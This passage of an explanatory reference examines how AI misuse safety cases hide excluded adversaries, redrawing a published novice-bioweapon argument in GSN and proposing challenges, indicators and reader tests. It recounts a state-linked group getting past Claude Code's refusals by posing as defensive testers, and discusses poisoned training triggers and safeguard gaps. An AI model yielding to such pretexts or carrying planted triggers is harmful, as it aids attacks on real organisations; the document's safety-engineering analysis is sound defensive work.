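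thezvi is also concerned about the threshold for novel biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He considers this a sensible main scenario but writes that it could lead Anthropic to overlook other routes. His broader objection is that choosing a few threats for close study can make them seem like the only ones. He still welcomes the report because Anthropic revealed problems it did not have to disclose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of the policy, can request an external review but had not done so for this report. He wants it to request one next time.

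### Google DeepMind's use of a security scale

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats security and deployment safeguards as parts of one strategy for keeping dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. It makes the dependence between the two as clear as Anthropic's 2026 recommendations do.

The September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework defines the misusers in the threshold itself. Its first threshold for CBRN weapons concerns a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm, so readers can see that a well-funded state programme is outside its scope.

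Google DeepMind's framework is less clear about thieves. For this threshold, it recommends security at about level 2 on the RAND scale, which protects against most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort, but not against determined criminal groups or state hackers. Anthropic says its 2025 standard covers organised cybercrime, so Google DeepMind's recommended level excludes more attackers, but readers must know or look up the RAND scale to realise this. The level number works like a GSN context element that names a document without stating the restriction it contains.

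### A state-backed group among the users

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. The group used Anthropic's service, so it did not need to steal the model. It got past the model's refusals partly by presenting the work as defensive security testing.

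The case shows that attackers outside the scope of a security standard can still use the product. A developer that considers state groups only as possible thieves of the model will miss this easier route. Monitoring can catch such a group, since Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts.

The ASL-3 argument concerned CBRN weapons, and the classifiers on Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. The policy in force at the time listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but set no threshold or required protections for them. The group broke Anthropic's usage rules, but no published ASL-3 claim said that the safeguards would stop it, so its misuse does not show that the ASL-3 argument was wrong.

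Readers also cannot judge from this case whether the limits for biological and chemical risks are in the right place. An AI agent can carry out many steps of a cyberattack itself because the whole attack takes place on computers. A biological or chemical weapons programme also needs materials, equipment and laboratory work, so a model's success in a cyberattack is weak evidence of how much it would help such a programme. Readers also cannot infer from one detected campaign how many others went unnoticed, or whether a state could steal the model's weights.

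Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), contains evidence closer to the biological question. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven areas of harm. According to WDBO, the report describes state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda, as well as attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons. The people behind those attempts are unnamed, so a reader cannot tell whether they were the novices the safeguards are supposed to stop or the state specialists the 2025 argument left out.

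## The AI misuse argument redrawn with its excluded adversaries in view

Readers had to compare several documents and check a footnote to find out which attackers Anthropic's 2025 argument excluded. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a way to keep such limits together, by making scope one of the four components of a safety case, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence.

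Under their proposal, the developer uses the scope component to describe the system and its users' access to it, and to state which later changes would require a new safety case. The developer also lists other restrictions there, such as an expiry date, assumptions, and uses the case does not cover. Their sketch for an imaginary model allows for one year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software. Once actual improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

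This list does not include attackers. The closest entry covers uses outside the scope, such as medical diagnosis. A developer can tell hospitals not to use a model for diagnosis, but a state weapons programme would ignore such a notice. Buhl and colleagues note in a footnote that a safety case may have to explain how the developer will prevent uses outside its scope. A separate scope component also has the same weakness as a context element, since someone can read the main claim without it.

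An author can put the limits in the main claim instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) can serve as an example. It argues that safeguards keep novices from using an AI assistant to make a pathogen. The first drawing below converts this argument into ordinary GSN. The second is this reference's own construction, and neither Clymer and colleagues nor SCSC have proposed it.

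### The argument in ordinary GSN

In this text version of a GSN diagram, each indented element supports the one above it, and "beside" introduces a context or assumption. The text version omits branches unrelated to attackers.

```
G0  The assistant does not raise class X risk above T
    beside: C1  Vocabulary table

    G1  Only pathway Y lets the assistant push class X risk above T
        Sn1  Expert assessment of capability tests

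    G2  While safeguards and policies hold, pathway Y risk stays below T

        G2.2  The evaluations limit the risk one month ahead

            G2.2.1  The main safeguard evaluation is conservative

                G2.2.1.4  The red team is more competent than novices
                    Sn2  Hiring and payment records

                G2.2.1.5  The assistant behaves as it did in the tests
                    beside: A1  Nobody who might poison the model
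                                wants to help novices

            G2.2.3  The uplift model is conservative
                beside: A2  Novices need at least two weeks to succeed

    G3  The safeguards stay in place or improve
        beside: A3  No outsider is likely to remove them
        Sn3  The developer's commitments
```

The drawing follows GSN's rules. A1 and A3, which Clymer and colleagues enter as evidence, become assumptions. A2 loses the expert assessment that supports it in the original, because GSN does not allow support for an assumption.

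Someone who reads only G0 to G3 cannot tell which misusers the developer tested for. The word "novices" first appears in an assumption three levels below the top goal, and it does not appear in a goal until one level below that. The drawing gives only the name of the table that defines a novice.

### Carrying the limit up to the top goal

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) advises authors whose evidence does not cover a claim to rephrase the goal directly above the evidence, either by making it less specific or by "bounding it more carefully". They should then work back up the argument and revisit every goal that depends on the one they changed. SCSC warns that this may weaken the whole line of argument.

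The hiring and payment records show that the red team outperforms novices. G2.2.1 can therefore claim only that the evaluation is conservative for novices, and the same limit applies to G2.2 and G2. At G0 the author has a choice, because G1 is supposed to deal with everyone else. Keeping G1 lets G0 stay unlimited, but G0 then depends on an expert assessment with no separate findings about trained scientists or state laboratories. Without G1, the top goal shrinks to what the developer measured:

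> The safeguarded assistant does not raise the risk from misuse attempts by novices through pathway Y above T.

Graydon's substitution rule, which replaces a defined term with its definition, then gives:

> The safeguarded assistant does not raise risk above T through attempts to make a pathogen by an individual who has little to no relevant experience, has less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

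The substitution also shows that the claim excludes groups, which the word "novice" does not make clear. The definition covers "an individual", and the vocabulary table gives "lone wolf" as an equivalent. Four untrained people who pool $10,000 each are a group with $40,000, so the claim does not cover them.

The new goal has more than 30 words, long enough that some readers may skim it. SCSC recommends keeping element text brief and warns against the "essay in the box", in which an author packs several claims into one goal. The new goal avoids that fault because it makes a single claim. Keeping the word "novices" would shorten it but would again hide the fact that groups are excluded.

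A claim can also be too qualified to be useful. SCSC's example is "some hazards have been identified", which is true but gives a safety argument little support. A claim about lone novices may likewise be too weak to justify releasing an assistant to the public. If so, the developer needs evidence about other attackers, and the longer wording makes that clearer.

### Definitions, beliefs and decisions

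The argument excludes people for different reasons, and an author can sort the exclusions by asking what would make each one wrong. Some follow from a definition, which cannot be false because it only fixes what a word means. Others rest on a belief about the world, which can be false whatever the author wants. Others come from a decision to accept a risk, which can be unwise, and the person who made it could have decided differently.

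| Exclusion | Kind | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Novice" means an individual with little to no experience and less than $30,000 | Definition | Nothing |
| An "attempt" lasts more than two weeks | Definition | Nothing |
| Novices cannot succeed in two weeks or less | Belief | A novice who succeeds sooner |
| Nobody who might poison the model wants to help novices | Belief | A poisoner with that motive |
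| No outsider is likely to remove the safeguards | Belief | A capable thief who wants the model |
| Only pathway Y can push class X risk above T | Belief, or a decision if nobody has checked | Enough risk from skilled attackers |

Clymer and colleagues use the two-week limit as both a definition and a belief. If an author kept only the definition, a novice who made a pathogen in ten days would not count as having made an "attempt", and the top goal would still be true. The author therefore has to state the belief too.

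The last row's category depends on the evidence. The statement would be a well-supported belief if an expert had good evidence that skilled attackers gain little from the assistant. If nobody has such evidence and the developer releases the assistant anyway, the developer has accepted the risk, even if nobody wrote the decision down.

Software for safety cases makes a similar distinction only in part. OMG's data model for assurance cases, *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), is now in beta for version 2.4. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) explains the six status marks an author can give a claim and compares them with GSN.

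| Status mark | Meaning | GSN equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The author makes the claim and supports it | Goal |
| needsSupport | The claim still needs argument or evidence | Undeveloped goal |
| assumed | The author takes the claim as true without evidence | Assumption |
| axiomatic | The parties agree that the claim needs no support | Justification |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument shows the claim to be false | A cross over the element, added in 2021 |
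| asCited | The claim's truth depends on another claim that it cites | None listed |

The model stores definitions separately, as terms in a controlled vocabulary. Its marks distinguish several kinds of belief, but none records that a person has accepted a risk.

If an author confuses a belief with a definition and puts it in a context element, software can also misclassify it. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), which connects GSN to the OMG model, treats a statement in a context element as axiomatic, giving the name of a project's contractor as an example. "No outsider is likely to remove the safeguards" would therefore count as an agreed fact in a context element, but as an unsupported statement in an assumption. However, SCSC's format stores every GSN claim as "asserted", so an assumption is marked correctly only when somebody converts the file to the OMG format, and the specification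 does not include the rules for doing so.

### Turning beliefs into goals

Once an author has identified a belief, they can redraw it as a goal, as Graydon did with the completeness of the hazard log. Rewording a belief can make it easier to check.

With little change, the belief about the two weeks becomes a goal, "Attempts of two weeks or less cannot succeed", next to a goal about longer attempts. Together the two goals cover attempts of any length, so the author can delete the two-week limit from the top goal, which makes that goal stronger.

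The belief about poisoning concerns the poisoner's motives, which a developer can hardly test. A poisoned model could help novices whatever the poisoner wanted, so the goal can be about the model instead: "No behaviour planted in training lets novices past the safeguards." Engineers can look for such behaviour by searching training data and testing for hidden triggers.

The belief about removing safeguards covers only outsiders. A better goal is "No copy of the assistant without working safeguards reaches novices", which also covers ordinary mistakes and employees who leak the model. Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the classifiers did not run for almost a year, would probably have been a counterexample to this goal.

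Clymer and colleagues provide no specific evidence for any of these goals, so each gets the hollow diamond that marks an undeveloped goal in GSN. The diamond is slightly ambiguous. SCSC defines it as marking a claim that the author has intentionally left undeveloped, which could mean that the work is still to come or that nobody plans to do it. In the text on OMG's issue tracker, "needsSupport" means the claim requires further evidence or argument. An author who uses the diamond should therefore state who will supply the evidence and when.

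Developers may prefer ovals to diamonds because a diamond can leave the top goal unsupported. Under the Assurance 2.0 rule that Barrett and colleagues describe, this happens if a doubt about any of the three new goals goes unanswered. The evidence is the same in the first drawing, but the three ovals there conceal the problem.

Some assumptions have to remain, or the author would need evidence for every statement, then evidence for that evidence. SCSC acknowledges that a critic can in theory always find another fact that defeats an inductive step, and advises reviewers to use judgement. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) is stricter and allows inductive steps only "if absolutely necessary", which pushes authors to state more of their conditions.

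An author can check whether the argument needs an assumption before keeping it. Clymer and colleagues assume that misuse attempts are independent. But expected harm is an average, and the average number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success, even if attempts tend to succeed or fail together. With 100 attempts and a 0.2% chance each, the expected number is 0.2 either way. Independence matters only if one novice's progress raises another's chance, for example because they share instructions, and the experts can include that effect in their estimates.

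The redrawn version still assumes that the assistant does not attract new attempts, because the calculation depends on it and nobody can count the people who would have tried without the assistant. The assumption now appears beside the top goal, where a reader will see it.

### An accepted risk with an owner

Removing G1 narrows the claim without reducing the risk from trained attackers, who can still use the assistant. The author has to state what happens to that risk.

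The first step is to stop novices from using up the whole threshold. Let U_N be the harm that the assistant adds through novices on pathway Y, and U_O the harm it adds in every other way within class X. The developer reserves part of the threshold, T_N, for novices:

> If U_N ≤ T_N and U_O ≤ T − T_N, then U_N + U_O ≤ T.

The conclusion is the original top goal. If T is 0.15 extra successes a year and T_N is 0.1, that leaves 0.05 for all other adversaries combined. The new top goal states only the first condition. The developer has no measurement for the second, so releasing the assistant means accepting the risk that the second condition is false.

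GSN has no element for an accepted risk, but a justification comes close. The author can put one beside the top goal listing which adversaries are excluded, who accepted the risk, why, and until when. The MOD already requires a formal record when somebody accepts a hazard.

The text should not claim that the remaining risk is small. Software that follows the 2019 comparison would mark a justification as axiomatic, which is reasonable for the fact that a manager signed a decision on a certain date, but not for an estimate that nobody has checked.

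This record corresponds to part of an Assurance 2.0 assessment. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists three perspectives for assessing a case: positive, negative and residual doubts. Barrett and colleagues divide residual doubts into evidential and contextual ones. Evidential doubts are about the quality or sufficiency of evidence, as when an expert assessment never considered microbiologists. Contextual doubts are about outside factors that the developer cannot control, such as how many skilled people want to make a pathogen. More research can reduce evidential doubts, but much of the contextual doubt may have to be accepted.

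### Counter-goals for doubtful exclusions

An exclusion can be unsound even when someone has given a reason for it and signed it, so the drawing also needs a place for objections. Version 3 of GSN added a Challenges arrow, a dashed line that runs from a goal or a solution to any element or link. A cross over the target shows that a challenge has defeated it. People can also challenge a challenge, and if they defeat that challenge, the original target becomes valid again.

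A counter-goal needs support like any other goal. SCSC considers the challenge complete only when someone has supported the counter-goal with an argument and evidence, and until then the target of the challenge is in doubt.

SCSC also tells authors to aim a challenge at the part of the argument it disputes. If the expert assessment behind G1 is accurate about everything the experts considered but doesn't cover trained scientists, the challenge belongs on the arrow from the assessment to G1. Another objection is that pathways can exceed T together even if none does alone, which disputes the step from G1, G2 and G3 to G0. GSN treats that step as a single inference, so the author has to insert a strategy element there and challenge that element.

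The methods differ on how far a defeat spreads. SCSC leaves this to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in the accompanying text. In one of its examples, a goal remains valid but has weaker support after losing one of its three supporting goals. *OntoGSN*, the machine-readable model of the notation, applies a fixed rule that an invalid assumption invalidates any element that has it as context. In Assurance 2.0, the loss of support reaches the top claim. A developer who wants to protect the main claim could therefore choose the most lenient method, so the safety case should state which rule applies.

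### The redrawn argument

The second drawing combines these steps. The date, the customers and the manager are invented, and ◇ marks an undeveloped goal.

```
R0  The hosted, safeguarded assistant adds no more than T_N of expected
    harm a year through attempts to make a pathogen by individuals with
    little to no relevant experience and less than $30,000

    beside: J1  This claim leaves out trained people, groups, anyone with
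                more money, and all other routes to class X harm. The
                head of deployment accepts that risk until 31 March,
                because only business customers have access and a trial
                with microbiologists ends that day.
        challenged by: CG1  The risk left out exceeds T - T_N  ◇

    beside: A4  The assistant does not attract new attempts
        challenged by: CG2  Easy access leads more people to try  ◇

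    R1  While the safeguards work as tested, attempts of more than two
        weeks add no more than T_N
        (support: the safeguard evaluation and uplift model)

    R2  Attempts of two weeks or less cannot succeed  ◇
        challenged by: CG3  Better AI systems shorten the work  ◇

    R3  No copy without working safeguards reaches these individuals  ◇
        challenged by: CG4  An employee or a thief could publish one  ◇

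    R4  No behaviour planted in training lets them past the safeguards  ◇
        challenged by: CG5  A planted trigger could become public  ◇
```

A manager who reads only R0 can tell that the claim does not cover a trained microbiologist. J1 records that nobody has shown the remaining risk to be acceptable and that a named post is responsible for it. If the trial shows that microbiologists gain little from the assistant, the developer can use the result against CG1. If they gain a lot, the result supports CG1, and the head of deployment has to reconsider.

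CG1 threatens the decision to release the assistant but not R0, because the claim about novices could be true even if trained people gained a great deal. In the first drawing, the claim and the decision both depend on the same top goal, so a reader could mistake good evidence about novices for a good reason to deploy.

### Observations that would count against an exclusion

A belief that is true at release can become false later. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, measurements taken during operation that show whether a safety case still holds. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that many examples of indicators exist, but why each contributes to safety often remains implicit. An author can make the reason explicit by linking each observation to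 the safety case element it would count against.

| Element | Observation |
|---|---|
| J1 | Trained microbiologists do much better with the assistant in the trial |
| A4 | Requests related to pathway Y rise sharply after release |
| R2 | A novice completes a harmless substitute for the work within two weeks |
| R3 | A test request reaches the model without passing through the classifiers |
| R4 | The red team finds a phrase that switches off refusals and traces it to the training data |

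In Clymer and colleagues' example, the safeguard tests that continue after release already serve as an indicator. But the risk estimate they produce covers only novices on pathway Y, so it would not change if a state laboratory began to use the assistant.

For R3, staff could use every route to the model to send harmless test requests that the classifiers should block. One such request through the contractors' platform would have revealed Anthropic's problem. If 100 test requests all trigger the classifiers, the 3/N rule from the Nimrod example still allows a failure rate of up to 3%. These tests also give no information about a stolen copy, and a careful thief would leave little evidence.

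Indicators can fail too. If the logging software stops working, the number of alerts falls to zero, which looks like good news. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the indicators perform as expected. For R3, a meta-indicator could be how many of the test requests staff send each week appear in the log.

### Crowding and software queries

The redrawn version is more crowded. Its top two levels contain 12 elements, including the challenges, compared with six in the first drawing, excluding its solutions. A real safety case with dozens of exclusions could become unreadable if drawn this way.

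For diagrams with many challenges, SCSC suggests using software that hides selected detail, putting challenges on a separate layer or in a separate module, or adding a context element that refers to the challenges already answered. Hiding answered challenges does little harm. But if an author also hides open ones such as CG1, readers won't see them, just as they wouldn't in the first drawing. SCSC notes that challenges left in a finished argument may represent doubts that people have accepted, which is a good reason to keep them visible.

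Software can also search an argument for its limits. *OntoGSN* stores a GSN argument as a database and lists 15 questions that it should help users to answer. They include which goals a "jailbreak" challenge affects, which of the lowest goals have no evidence, and which evidence is more than 180 days old. None of the 15 asks about assumptions, but a short query in the same language would list every assumption at or below the top goal:

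```
SELECT ?assumption ?text WHERE {
  case:G0 gsn:supportedBy* ?element .
  ?element gsn:inContextOf ?assumption .
  ?assumption a gsn:Assumption ; gsn:statement ?text .
}
```

The query's first line follows the support arrows down from G0 through any number of levels, and the other two lines collect the assumptions beside each element. For the first drawing, the query returns A1, A2 and A3. GSN has no rule that shows lower assumptions beside the top goal, and the query partly makes up for this.

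The query would miss the definition of a novice, which is in a table that a context element refers to. It also could not find an assumption that nobody wrote down. *OntoGSN* does not check whether statements make sense, so a person still has to decide which results concern attackers.

Some file formats cannot store the counter-goals. SCSC's metamodel is for Version 2 of GSN, which had no Challenges arrow, and the metamodel's rules forbid counter-relationships. A developer using a tool based on it would have to keep CG1 to CG5 somewhere else.

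### What attackers could learn

Publishing a list of excluded adversaries might help them, and how much depends on how detailed the list is. A trained microbiologist would learn from J1 that the developer has not measured how much the assistant helps people like her. She would still have to get past the safeguards, and she could find out how useful the assistant is by trying it. The argument beneath R3 is more sensitive, because it might reveal which employees can copy the model or which systems lack monitoring.

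A developer can publish the claims and keep such arguments private. In the OMG model, an author can create an interface that cites selected claims from a private package. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a European train control system, in which the makers of the on-board and trackside equipment disclose only their top claims. If a developer disclosed only G0 in this way, outsiders would learn nothing about novices, but disclosing only R0 would show them the limit.

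Outsiders then have to trust that someone has examined the private part. Buhl and colleagues say that safety cases may not be fully public and that their length and technical content could make them hard to scrutinize. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits.

### What nobody has tested on readers

The steps rest mostly on logic and professional experience. Graydon reported no trial of substitution. SCSC draws its advice about wording and structure from "real-world" experience, and illustrates challenges with an invented example. The evaluation of *OntoGSN* consisted of software checks, the 15 questions and feedback from specialists, so it does not show whether readers notice limits. The three-way sorting and the use of a justification to record an accepted risk are new here, and nobody has tested them. Buhl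 and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases in general are effective, although most practitioners consider them effective.

An experiment like the one proposed for the factory press could compare the two drawings. Each participant would see one drawing and say whether the argument shows that the assistant is safe when a trained microbiologist uses it. A second question, about an untrained person with $5,000, would identify participants who answer "no" to everything. If half the readers of the first drawing answered the microbiologist question correctly, researchers would need roughly 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70% with the second.

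A third group could see the redrawn version with "novices" in R0 instead of the full definition. If they answered the microbiologist question as well as readers of the full definition, the shorter goal might be the better choice for showing that trained attackers are excluded. The researchers should also ask about four untrained friends with $40,000, because only the full definition explicitly excludes them.
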